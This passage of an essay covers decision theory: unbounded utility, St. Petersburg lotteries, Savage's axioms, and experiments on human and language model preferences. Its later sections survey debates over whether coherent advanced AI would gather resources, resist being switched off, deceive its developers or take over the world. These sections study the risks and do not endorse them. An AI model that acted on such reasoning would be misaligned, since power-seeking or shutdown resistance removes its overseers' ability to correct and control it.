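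If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, a weaker form of Dominance is enough to produce a contradiction. It requires only that a mixture of lotteries is better than an outcome if every lottery in the mixture is better than that outcome, and likewise for worse. For example, a lottery might offer a half chance of winning 1 unit of utility, a quarter chance of losing 3, an eighth chance of winning 9, a sixteenth chance of losing 27, and so on. If we pair the first result with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every pair has a negative expected utility (the first contributes 0.5 − 0.75), so the lottery is worse than nothing. But if we leave the first result by itself and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, every part has a positive expected utility, so the lottery is better than nothing.

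Christiano thought Unbounded Utilities was the easiest condition to give up. But he added that it only describes how someone feels about extreme outcomes, and that it isn't clear we can ask them to feel differently.

### Why Savage's axioms impose a limit

Savage's representation theorem applies only to bounded utility functions, a restriction he didn't intend. Wakker (1993) recounts in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* that Savage and Peter Fishburn discovered it after Savage had published his axioms.

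Savage's theory requires the agent to compare all acts, where an act is a rule that assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. If there are outcomes worth at least 2, 4, 8 and so on, then one of these acts is a St. Petersburg ticket, and Savage's seventh axiom leads to a contradiction. The axiom says that if an agent finds one act at least as good as every outcome a second act could produce, she must find the first act at least as good as the second. Suppose Lin compares her ticket with an improved one whose $2 prize is raised to $3. The improved ticket is better because it pays more on the first toss and the same otherwise. But Lin prefers her own ticket to every finite prize, including every prize the improved ticket could pay, so the seventh axiom implies that her ticket is at least as good as the improved one.

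This argument needs both the seventh axiom and the assumption that preferences over all acts are complete. Wakker, who shares Aumann's doubts about completeness, blames the completeness assumption. He knows of no sensible complete ordering of acts with infinite expected utility.

### Limiting the lotteries

An unbounded function can give a finite expected utility to many lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. If Lin gets n dollars with probability 1/2ⁿ, there is no limit to what she might win, but her expected utility is 2 if each dollar is worth one unit of utility to her. Wakker therefore doesn't require the agent to compare every act, and adds two conditions. Each act that remains must be as good as some act with finitely many outcomes, which excludes the St. Petersburg ticket. And if the agent prefers an act to one with finitely many outcomes, she must still prefer it after its prizes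 are capped at some high enough level. With these conditions and versions of Savage's other axioms, Wakker proves that the agent maximizes expected utility, even if her function is unbounded. Fishburn had already found such axioms, in *Unbounded Expected Utility* (1975), for lotteries whose probabilities are given. Countable independence also holds here, as long as both mixtures are among the lotteries admitted.

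*Utility need not be bounded* defends a similar repair by comparing it with integration. Mathematicians accept that some functions, such as sine, have no integral over the whole number line, and they don't conclude from this that numbers have an upper limit. We could likewise accept that some gambles have no utility without concluding that utility is bounded. A reader objected that this is like claiming to have escaped Arrow's theorem about voting by excluding the elections that cause trouble, because people who think they might face a St. Petersburg lottery may well have preferences about it that the repaired theory doesn't cover. The reply was that Savage's axioms don't cover those preferences either.

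The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued that anyone who offers a St. Petersburg ticket is a liar, because no bank could pay all the prizes. If so, perhaps nobody ever faces such a lottery. *Unbounded Utility* (Goodsell 2023) replies that the expected utility can be infinite even if the bank is unreliable. Suppose the chance that it pays a prize of 2ⁿ is only 1/n. The expected utility is then 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which is still infinite. If the chance is 1/n², the sum is finite, about 1.64. So a person with an unbounded utility function has to know how fast the probability of enormous prizes falls as the prizes grow, and she can't learn this from decision theory.

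### Ranking the tickets anyway

Goodsell keeps all the lotteries, an unbounded utility function, and versions of completeness, transitivity and ordinary independence, along with stochastic dominance. He gives up countable independence and proves that the remaining principles are consistent. The proof relies on comparing lotteries with their prizes capped. If we cap the St. Petersburg prizes at $1,024, the ticket has an expected value of $11. If we add a dollar to every prize before applying the same cap, the expected value is just under $12. The ticket with the extra dollar has the higher expected value however far we raise the cap, so we rank it higher, although both tickets have infinite expected utility without a cap.

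For some pairs of lotteries, which one has the higher expected value may keep changing as the cap rises. Goodsell shows that we can extend the ranking to these pairs, but the construction relies on a set-theoretic choice that nobody can write out in full. His principles also don't guarantee that expected utility ranks all lotteries with finite expectations. The lottery that pays n dollars with probability 1/2ⁿ has an expected value of $2, but with any cap its expected value is slightly less. Ranking by caps therefore puts it below a sure $2. Goodsell's principles allow this ranking but don't require it, and he thinks we should be suspicious of extending the expected utility rule from finite lotteries to infinite ones. Lin can adopt his theory, but she will still be willing to pay to avoid learning what her ticket is worth.

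In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) gives such lotteries infinite values of different sizes. He uses the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers that we can add, multiply and compare much like ordinary ones. The number ω corresponds to the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on. To value Lin's ticket, Ord goes through the possible utilities in order and keeps a running total of their contributions. The total reaches 1 at a utility of 2, reaches 2 at a utility of 4, and reaches 3 at a utility of 8. The ticket is therefore worth the logarithm of ω to base 2, rounded down, and a 50% chance of getting the ticket is worth half as much.

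These values depend on the order in which we add the contributions. If we add them toss by toss instead, we get ω, which is much larger. Ord also has to give up continuity or restate it to allow infinitely small probabilities. His numbers don't help Lin when she learns what B has paid, because A is still worth more to her than any finite amount.

Another response is to deny that lotteries offering the same prizes with the same probabilities must be equally good. For example, three tickets could depend on the same series of coin tosses. The first ignores the opening toss and plays the St. Petersburg game from the second toss onward. The second pays $2 if the opening toss is heads and twice as much as the first ticket if it is tails. The third pays $2 on tails and twice as much as the first ticket on heads. All three offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, but however the coin lands,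 the second and third together pay exactly $2 more than two copies of the first. If the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its parts, the three tickets can't all be equally good. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane conclude that coherence in Bruno de Finetti's sense, which rules out accepting bets that together guarantee a loss, sometimes requires a person to prefer one such ticket to another. This response keeps the unbounded utility function but gives up von Neumann and Morgenstern's starting point, that how good a gamble is depends only on its outcomes and their probabilities.

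### Squeezing a function under a ceiling

One way to bound Lin's utility function u is to replace it with u/(u + 100), which rises with u but never reaches 1. Her cousin Max, who has this bounded function, ranks sums of money exactly as she does but ranks some gambles differently.

| Option | Lin | Max |
|---|---|---|
| $100 for certain | 100 | 0.5 |
| $300 for certain | 300 | 0.75 |
| An even chance of $300 or nothing | 150 | 0.375 |
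| The St. Petersburg ticket | infinite | about 0.062 |

Lin prefers an even chance of $300 to a sure $100, and Max prefers the $100. He would not trade it for an even chance of any sum, however large, because $100 has a utility of 0.5 for him and every sum has a utility below 1. He values the St. Petersburg ticket at about $6.57. Bounding Lin's function would solve the problem of infinite lotteries, but it would also change her preferences about simple ones. Ord objects to bounded utility for this reason. With a bound, for instance, we can't hold that creating another happy life always adds the same value, however many other people there will be.

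Goodsell uses an example with chocolate to show how strange this can be. Suppose a world with n happy people has a utility of n/(n + 1), and a chocolate bar for the only person in a world adds a millionth. One gamble gives an even chance of one happy person with a chocolate bar or ten million happy people. A second gives an even chance of one happy person without the bar or a billion happy people. The first gamble is better, because going from ten million people to a billion adds only about a ten-millionth. Even if the bar added less utility, the extra lives would still add less than the bar when the populations were large enough.

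Defenders of bounded utility can reply that our intuitions about huge numbers are unreliable. Experiments have found that people will pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 20,000. But if these intuitions are unreliable, so is the intuition that it is foolish to pay a lot for a tiny chance of an enormous prize. Russell and Isaacs say they are not sure what to think. They find the case for countable independence strong, but they also see nothing wrong with a Methuselah who would give up a dollar for any chance of living longer, however small, if the number of extra years were large enough. A bounded utility function rules out this preference if a dollar always adds the same utility.

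Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, notes that countable independence and continuity together require a bounded real-valued utility function. He proves that without continuity, the preferences that satisfy countable independence are those we can represent by ordered lists of bounded utilities, which may be infinitely long. Grace's preferences would qualify if she put one ceiling on the value of lives and another on the value of money.

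### What "any function" can still mean

If the list of outcomes is finite, every utility function on it is bounded, because some outcome has the highest utility and some outcome has the lowest. Its expected values therefore satisfy even countable independence. If the list is infinite, any utility function still works for lotteries with finitely many outcomes, but only a bounded function works for all lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. An unbounded function works only if we exclude the lotteries for which it has no finite expectation.

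The bound doesn't restrict which sure outcomes an agent may prefer. We can compress both the doctor's function and the saboteur's into a bounded range without changing how either ranks sure outcomes. But the bound rules out some attitudes to risk. If prizes can be arbitrarily large, no bounded function fits a person who would always give up a sure sum for an even chance of three times as much.

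## What must be added to the formalism before it predicts or advises

A bound on utility rules out very little. Ann, Ben, the saboteur and the twitching robot can all have bounded functions, so we can't predict what an agent will do next if we know only that it has one. Economists and AI researchers who reason with utility functions rarely use the formalism alone. They also assume something about which function the agent has, and that assumption can be false.

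### One gamble that predicts another

Economists sometimes assume that a person's utility depends only on wealth and has a fixed curvature, so that the value of an extra dollar falls at a constant rate as the person gets richer. Suppose it halves for Omar with every $1,000 he gains. If w is his wealth in thousands of dollars, we can use the function

u(w) = −(½)ʷ.

The numbers are all negative, and they rise toward zero as he gets richer.

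Suppose we offer Omar an even chance of losing $100 or winning a larger sum. With this function, he accepts only if the prize is above about $107.45. Conversely, if we find that he starts to accept at $107.45, then on our assumption his function must be this one or a rescaling of it, and we can use it to predict choices he hasn't made yet. If the possible loss is $1,000, he should refuse even if the prize is a billion dollars. Losing would double the negative number that measures his present utility, and no prize could raise that number above zero, so the average utility of the two outcomes is below his present utility. He should also still want $107.45 to risk $100 after inheriting a fortune, because the inheritance multiplies every number in the comparison by the same factor.

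Many people who would refuse the small gamble would gladly take an even chance of a billion dollars. If Omar would too, our theory about him is false. Some utility function still fits both choices, since his curve might flatten as he gets richer, or he might mind losing money whatever his wealth. But we would have to say which, and the new theory would make new predictions. The axioms connect his answer about $107.45 with the gamble for a billion only because we had already excluded most utility functions.

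We also knew Omar's beliefs, because we agree with him about the odds of a coin toss. But if he refuses to buy some shares, he may dislike risk or expect the price to fall. An observer who is free to choose both utilities and beliefs for Omar can account for almost anything he does.

### From intelligence to goals

Arguments about advanced AI often leave out this kind of assumption. Rohin Shah used to hear people argue, roughly, that a superintelligent system will follow the principles of rationality, so it will satisfy the axioms and we can model it as maximizing expected utility. They concluded that it will gather resources and resist being switched off, since both help with almost any goal.

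Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, rejects the last step. Every policy fits some utility function, including that of the twitching robot, which doesn't gather anything. Neither does an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with "A", or one that follows a table of actions filled in at random. Shah relies on intuition for what "goal-directed" means, but none of these agents seems to be aiming at anything. They could even be intelligent in the sense that they contain excellent forecasts of what each action would lead to, while their actions depend on something else.

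People also worry that even a slightly wrong utility function would lead to disaster. Shah replies that this depends on the function. Suppose a function gives 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to the rest, but mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. That function is slightly wrong, but the worst result of the error is a sore toe. The worry is reasonable for functions that get a broad concept wrong, such as whether people care that their experiences are real.

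Shah argued only that we can't infer goals from intelligence alone. He thought that people were likely to build goal-directed systems, and that a system with an explicit utility function would usually be goal-directed, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple.

Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts the argument but thinks it misses a connection. Any system *can* be modeled as a maximizer, but for some systems this is the best way to predict them. We could work out a chess program's next move by following its code on paper, but it is much quicker to ask what we would do if we wanted to win. The twitching robot is different. A program that predicts it by printing "twitch" over and over is short. A program that models the whole world, and then picks the action whose consequences match the robot's actual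 ones, is much longer and predicts no better. Fernandez suggests that a system is goal-directed when the shortest program that predicts it treats it as a maximizer. (The lengths depend on the programming language, but only up to a fixed amount.)

Shah replied that for many people without technical training, the best available model of a laptop is that it wants something, yet they needn't fear that it will take over the world. This objection weakens the version of the test that depends on what the observer knows more than the version based on the shortest program. Another commenter raised a more practical difficulty with using the test to predict whether a proposed AI would deceive us. We have to work out the AI's behavior before we can tell whether a maximizer is the best model of it, and knowing its behavior would already tell us whether it would deceive us.

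### Pressure on agents that already want something

Katja Grace, who wrote the 2021 AI Impacts essay on coherence and goal-directed behavior, thought readers were concluding too much from Shah's argument. The argument is about what coherence logically implies, but a forecaster needs probabilities. Coherence might leave every kind of behavior possible and still make some kinds much more likely.

Her main reason is that an agent can look coherent without being so. Imagine two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settles the argument. In another of her examples, an AI assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, then pays $2 more for one with morning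 classes. It then accepts a $1 discount for limiting the membership to evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for less access than the original $5 membership gave. An observer could suppose that the assistant wanted exactly this series of deals. But if the assistant wants its owner to have both gym access and money, and weighs them differently each time, it has a reason to change.

Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed, because an agent that sometimes works for a thing and sometimes against it achieves little, like a company that keeps switching between three chief executives with different plans. She also expects a reformed agent to resemble its old self. If it was indifferent about buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls, she thinks it is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to start wanting some exact sequence of purchases. This example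 is weaker than the gym example, because an agent that doesn't respond when the price rises from ten to fifteen has a gap like Clara's, and like her it can avoid losses by remembering what it turned down, without settling on a price.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists the conditions an agent must meet before it corrects its own inconsistent preferences. It must notice the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to make the correction worthwhile, and be able to change its preferences. It must also treat the loss as a reason to change, rather than conclude that losing money must be good because each trade was. The people who built it may make the change instead if its mistakes harm them. Nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Grace points out that humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and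 still make the Allais choices.

Shah and Grace compared their views and found little to disagree about. Grace distinguished weak goals, where an agent takes some outcomes into account some of the time, from strong goals, where it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah accepted that an agent with weak goals has a reason to acquire strong ones, but he doubted that every intelligent system has even weak goals. A superintelligent expert system, for example, might not care about anything.

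### Health points

In the comments on the AI Impacts essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that nobody can yet say what it means for a real agent to be an expected utility maximizer. If we define its preferences by its behavior, Shah's recipe applies, so every agent qualifies. Grace appeals to preferences inside the agent, but when she has to say which internal features count, she mentions a tendency to favor certain outcomes in many different circumstances, which is also behavior.

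Ngo compared utility with the health points of characters in games, who die when their points reach zero. We could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always good. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but that doesn't mean that we have health points or that the theorems apply to us.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, liked the analogy and used it against Ngo. Suppose, he argued, someone proved that doctors deciding which patients to treat first do best by assigning health points, with a bullet in the thigh subtracting five from anyone's total. This would be a great advance, even if nobody had defined "damage". Ngo agreed that it could help doctors set priorities. But he wouldn't want anyone to design an artificial liver by trying to maximize its health points, because a designer needs to know about cells, tissues and metabolic pathways. He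 thinks people who reason about the design of advanced AI in terms of utilities make the same mistake, because understanding a system's goals requires knowing how its concepts, desires and instincts work together.

Omar's function is like the doctors' health points. It may predict his choices between small gambles well without describing how he makes them, and it may fail completely when the prize is a billion dollars. Arguments about AI safety usually concern similarly unfamiliar situations, such as what a system will do when nobody can stop it. We can rely on a function that fits the system's past behavior only to the extent that we have reason to think it will still apply in those situations.

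### What training selects for

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a later comment on Shah's 2018 post, said that Shah had missed how the argument works in practice. If we train an AI by grading the outcomes it later achieves, strategies that trade in circles, like Felix's paid swaps of fruit, will get worse grades, and training will remove them. Natural selection does the same to animals, which is why they mostly behave as if they ranked their desires. Neither process rewards histories full of circular trades, so the argument still holds even though an agent might strongly prefer such histories.

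Another commenter accepted this argument but pointed out that it needs both a reason to believe that the AI will care about outcomes and the claim that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will behave dangerously. Shah had objected to people who offered only the second part. An AI might want above all to avoid planning ahead and to act at random from moment to moment, and getting better at this wouldn't make it seek power. Yudkowsky's remarks about training supply the first part. Competition between developers, or the carelessness of a few of them, might also supply it, though people dispute each of these arguments.

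(Caring about outcomes doesn't have to mean caring about the world at a single time. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads in every year of the next thousand. This is a goal about the future, although the state of the world in any one year may not show whether the author has achieved it.)

The participants also argued about whether Yudkowsky's claim about training was a "coherence argument". One used the term for a wide range of arguments, including this one. The other replied that people had always used it more narrowly, and that a prediction about how companies will train their systems is a different kind of claim. The label matters less than the evidence needed, because judging Yudkowsky's claim requires knowing what developers reward, while a proof can be checked without knowing anything about AI companies.

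We can build this information into the formalism by treating two histories as the same outcome whenever training would never grade them differently. If no grader cares which random pattern the robot twitches in, all such patterns count as one outcome, and no utility function can give the robot's own pattern a different utility from the rest. Shah's recipe then fails because of a fact about graders, so if we are wrong about what they reward, we will also exclude the wrong functions.

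The classroom stock market, where the pupils want only to make the prices show funny numbers, illustrates what happens when the first part is missing. One reply to this example was that the market still grows more coherent once the pupils run out of money. Training may work in a similar way, since methods that earn higher scores displace the rest. But the market has this effect only because it takes money to move a price, so it wouldn't remove a pupil's odd preference about something that costs nothing, such as the color of the trading slips. Training likewise puts no direct pressure on preferences that don't affect the score, so an AI trained on outcomes may become very good at producing them and still care about other things. The commenter who came up with the classroom example replied that the dispute about AI is largely about whether it will care almost exclusively about outcomes, so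 what happens to a market doesn't settle it.

The second part also has critics. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) argues that agents can maximize a utility function without taking over the world, because they can care about more than the material state of things. Even an agent that cares only about a particular house might seem certain to always want more power, to make the house a little safer. But a guard who thinks seizing power is worse than losing the house also has a utility function.

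### How much does a mouse want cheese?

In the discussion with Ngo, Adam Shimi hoped to capture goal-directedness by restricting the set of utility functions. A function that picks out one exact course of events doesn't look like a goal, so we could leave it out. Ngo doubted that this would be enough unless the functions referred to the agent's own concepts. He said that translating such concepts into mathematics had been the main project of an earlier era of AI research and had failed badly.

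In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) offer a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, which doesn't require us to look inside the agent. Like Fernandez, they start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system if this helps us predict it.

To calculate an agent's goal-directedness, we first choose a utility function that the agent might be pursuing. For each level of expected utility the agent could reach, we find the policy that reaches it while being otherwise as random as possible, so that we assume nothing about the agent except how well it pursues the goal. We then pick the policy that best predicts the agent's actions. The agent's goal-directedness is how much better this policy predicts those actions than the assumption that all actions are equally likely.

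Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. The mouse can smell where it is and goes toward it 80% of the time. Our candidate function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The imaginary mouse that predicts best also goes toward the cheese with a probability of 0.8. We score a prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened:

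0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

A prediction of 50% each way scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness toward cheese. This measure is 0.69 for a mouse that always finds the cheese and 0 for one that chooses at random.

Rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score, nor should it, since the scale isn't a fact about the agent. An agent scores 0 for any goal its actions can't affect. Other features are less intuitive. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure picks up any pattern that is unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that we could count such cases as negative. Scores also grow with the number of decisions. The mouse that is right 80% of the time would score about 19 across 100 separate choices like this one, far more than a perfect mouse with a single choice.

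A claim about goals can fail under this measure. Suppose we say that a mouse wants cheese, then find that it always turns left. It gets the cheese half the time, so the cheese function predicts the mouse's turns no better than a coin toss, and the score is 0.

Often we don't know which function to try. We may suspect that a video recommender is trying to influence what its users like, but not know in which direction. MacDermott and colleagues let us choose a set of candidate functions and use whichever predicts best. The score depends on the set. If we add a function that rewards being on the left, the score of the mouse that always turns left rises from 0 to 0.69. If we allow every function on histories, including those from Shah's recipe, every agent with a deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, including the twitching robot. A researcher who wants an informative score should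 therefore choose the candidates before watching the agent, just as we assumed a fixed curvature before predicting Omar's choices.

Even a function as simple as "the number of twitches" gives the robot the maximum score, because the measure compares a goal with random behavior, and any regular habit is easier to predict than random behavior. Fernandez instead compares the goal with the best explanation that doesn't mention goals, and the short program that prints "twitch" is a better explanation than the goal. His test matches our intuitions about the robot better, but it is much harder to apply because we would have to find the shortest program.

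### Knowing one's own function

A person who wants advice needs to know even more than an observer who wants predictions. Qiaochu Yuan's *Against utility functions* describes two ways people go wrong when they think they know their own utility function. The milder error is to say bizarre things about what it implies that they, or perhaps everyone, should do. The worse error, which Yuan hoped was rare, is to do those things.

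Suppose Nina decides that her utility is the number of lives she saves, and calculates that she should stop visiting her sick father and spend the time raising money for malaria nets. The theorem doesn't support this conclusion, because it derives a function from a person's preferences, and Nina chose the function first. If she is appalled at the thought of abandoning her father, that is evidence that the function isn't hers. She may still decide on reflection that she ought to visit less often. Savage let an argument change his mind about the Allais choices, but he corrected one choice by appealing to one axiom he accepted, and he didn't need to know his utility function to do it.

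One respondent to Yuan defended utility as an ideal, arguing that without utility functions we can't talk about maximizing expected utility, so we can't say what a perfectly rational person would do. But the respondent agreed with much of the warning. Acting consistently on the wrong values is often worse than being irrational, so we shouldn't act as if we had the right function until we know how to find it. Others rejected the ideal itself, because intelligent people go on making the Allais choices after being shown the conflict. A more modest suggestion was that even someone with partial preferences and partial information can rank some of her possible actions, which is enough to show that some decisions are mistakes. For example, Clara can know that she shouldn't throw away a dollar without knowing how she ranks the egg and the album.

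Another participant thought the axioms gave good advice to anyone with a single clear aim. A betting office, for example, should make sure that no customer can place a set of bets that wins whatever happens. But most of life has no such aim. The participants discussed a man who wants a relationship when he is single and wants to be single when he is in one. This looks like a cycle, and one commenter guessed that he might gladly take a pill to stop himself from switching. Someone else pointed out that the pill would leave him single forever or in his present relationship forever, and he might sensibly refuse both. Perhaps he wants intimacy and freedom all the time, and notices only the one he lacks. If so, he would do better to look for a relationship that leaves him some freedom than to work out how much freedom a unit of intimacy is worth.

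## Whether people and language models have utility functions

If Nina chose the wrong utility function, as her horror at abandoning her father suggests, presumably some other function is the right one. People disagree about what would make it right. On the as-if view, a utility function is Nina's if it ranks lotteries as her choices do, whatever happens in her head. On the realist view, something in Nina must correspond to the function and help to produce her choices. Someone who holds the as-if view therefore needs only enough of Nina's choices to see whether a function fits them. A realist also needs evidence that the utilities affect something besides her choices, such as what she fears or how hard she tries.

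### A bank machine and a blow to the head

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that a representation theorem can't show that people actually choose by maximizing expected utility. We can represent a bank machine as a human teller who never gets tired, but that doesn't make it one. Similarly, we can represent a person as maximizing expected utility when they may make their choices in some other way.

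Their main example is Sherlock Holmes, who starts out as an expected utility maximizer. A blow to the head then gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and believes a certain plan would do it, yet he still prefers and chooses the plan that keeps her safe. A theorem that starts from his preferences still assigns him his old beliefs and utilities, which no longer describe his mind.

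Such a blow would be impossible if a person's desires couldn't differ from her preferences in this way. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this is an extra assumption, and they look for a plausible version of it. If everybody's preferences satisfied the axioms, and the utilities derived from them measured what people really want, it would be hard to explain why many people would drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries but not on a $2,295 computer. We could say that they love a large percentage discount, but if we include every habit and impulse in the utilities, they stop measuring what people want.

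A more cautious claim is that expected utility theory describes people approximately. Meacham and Weisberg reply that other theories, such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, predict choices better, though they note that some researchers disagree. An even more cautious claim is that the numbers would describe a person's desires if her preferences satisfied the axioms. But we have no evidence about such people, and they might satisfy the axioms without weighing anything by its probability. We could also define utility as whatever the theorem assigns, but then Dreier's objection to telling people to maximize it applies.

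An as-if theorist can accept most of this. She uses Ben's function to predict his choices and doesn't care how he makes them. But she can't say he took the coffee because it had more utility, since for her "had more utility" means only that he prefers it. And if another theory predicts his choices better, she has little reason to keep hers.

Even the as-if view assumes that there are preferences for the function to fit. In a 2007 blog post, the statistician Andrew Gelman objected that people's preferences generally don't exist until someone asks about them or gives them a decision to make. He therefore doesn't think that a person has a preexisting utility function for money that we could discover. One reader replied that people needn't be aware of their utility function or know in advance how they would compare every pair of options, as long as they can compare them when they come up. Another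 compared preferences to probabilities, which perhaps don't exist either but make useful models.

The first reply works only if the person would give the same answer however the question was asked. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment, many people's choices depended on whether the question mentioned lives saved or deaths, so the wording had helped create the preference. Gelman similarly suggests that when "revealed preferences", which are inferred from choices, conflict, it may not make sense to think of them as preferences. We can test for such conflicts by asking people many related questions and checking whether their answers are consistent.

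### Dividing points between two accounts

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) ran a large test of this kind, reported in *Who Is (More) Rational?*. They gave 1,182 adults from a Dutch survey panel 25 decisions each. In each decision, a person divided points between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that both were equally likely to be chosen. The exchange rate between the accounts varied from one decision to the next. At the end, a computer picked one decision, and the person received a quarter of a euro for each point in the account that paid out.

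Suppose Ines can put up to 100 points in the first account, up to 50 in the second, or any mixture on the straight line between those two options. She puts 20 in the first and 40 in the second. Later the limits are swapped, and she puts 40 in the first and 20 in the second. Each time, she could have chosen the other division and had a fifth of her budget left over. Her choices therefore imply that she prefers each division to the other, and no utility function that rises with the number of points fits both choices.

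Choi and colleagues measure such conflicts, including longer cycles, by how much we would have to shrink a person's budgets to remove them all. For Ines this is 20%, so she scores 0.80. A person without conflicts scores 1. The average in the Dutch sample was 0.881. In an earlier experiment with students and staff at Berkeley, the average was 0.954, even though they made twice as many decisions and so had more chances to contradict themselves. In the Dutch sample, older people scored about 0.05 lower than younger people, and people with low incomes scored about 0.03 lower than those with high incomes.

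The test mainly checks transitivity. It can't detect a failure of completeness, because everybody has to choose some division. It also doesn't test independence, so a person with a perfect score could still make the Allais choices. She could also put all her points in the first account every time, even when points in the second are cheaper. Her choices would fit a utility function that counts only the first account, but they would make no sense when both accounts are equally likely to pay.

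To catch choices like these, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's decisions, with the two accounts swapped, and recalculated the score. The average fell to 0.733. The second score is a closer test of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, which treats 20 points in one account and 40 in the other as the same lottery whichever account has the 40. So most people came fairly close to maximizing *some* function of the two accounts, but less close to maximizing one that depends only on the prizes and their chances.

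Choi and colleagues also found that households had 15 to 19% more wealth when the person in charge of their finances scored one standard deviation higher, even after allowing for income, education and other differences. A realist might take this as evidence that the test measures something lasting in people, but what it measures may be skill at making decisions rather than a particular set of utilities.

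*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) also applies the test to the supermarket purchases of 1,055 consumers, grouped by month. Such data are harder to interpret because tastes change. A shopper who becomes a vegetarian in June may look inconsistent over the year even if her preferences were coherent every day.

### Do people want to obey the axioms?

We can't tell from a low score whether a person made a slip or rejects the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to separate the two in a study of 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Participants first saw six rules for choosing between lotteries, including transitivity and independence, with colored circles standing for the lotteries. For each rule, they could either have a choice made for them according to the rule or choose for themselves, and their decision could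 affect how much money they received. For example, someone who accepted transitivity and chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than C.

On average, about 85% accepted each rule. Only about one in ten accepted the opposite rules, such as one that gives you C rather than A after you have chosen A over B and B over C, so they weren't just agreeing with everything.

Participants then made 33 choices between actual lotteries, many of them taken from earlier experiments in which people had broken the rules. Of those who had accepted independence, 75% broke it at least once, and of those who had accepted transitivity, 43% did. Nielsen and Rehbeck picked the questions to produce violations, so these figures don't show how often people break the rules in ordinary life. Accepting a rule made no clear difference to whether people followed it.

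Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the choices they had made. People could change their choices, give up the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and changed nothing in 37%.

So when people removed a conflict, they usually treated the choice as the mistake, as Savage did with his Allais choices. This supports the reply that people who break the axioms are often failing by their own standards. But it doesn't show that they had a utility function all along. On Gelman's view, the experiment may have helped create their final preferences. The 37% are also hard to explain. Some may have thought a rule was usually right and accepted it to avoid having to choose. In a shorter online experiment about independence, people who scored lower on a test of careful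 thinking were more likely to bring their choices into line with the axiom. They may have made more slips to begin with, or been easier to persuade.

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a few experiments that have tested whether people break axioms on purpose. Nielsen and Rehbeck didn't test completeness or continuity, and they say their design can't identify indifference. Their design therefore couldn't identify a preferential gap like Clara's either.

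### Parrots and property rights

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of questions without tiring it, and can examine the computation behind its answers. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws a token at random according to them. The same question can therefore get different answers.

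For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each of 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often the model picked each one.

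They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), as if its utility varied a little every time the model considered it. If the variations are independent and follow a bell curve, the probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. If the parrot's average is one unit above that of some other outcome, and both spreads are 1, the model should pick the parrot about 76% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues chose the averages and spreads that fitted the recorded choices best, then checked how well they predicted the model's preferences.

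The predictions became more accurate and cycles became rarer as the models became more capable. If the choices were random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, but in the largest models fewer than 1% did. Mazeika and colleagues call preferences "coherent" when they are complete and transitive, which is less than the four VNM axioms require.

They also included lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They inferred each lottery's utility from the model's choices, as they did for other outcomes, and compared it with the expected utility of its prizes. The difference shrank as the models became more capable, even when the model had to work out the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of the individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances.

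The distances between the fitted utilities come from how often the model's choice between two outcomes changes, whereas Ben's 0.6 for coffee came from the gambles he would accept. The axioms don't connect these two measures, so their rough agreement is surprising and informative. But the test checks independence and continuity only together and only for the lotteries in the experiment, and the error, though shrinking, isn't zero.

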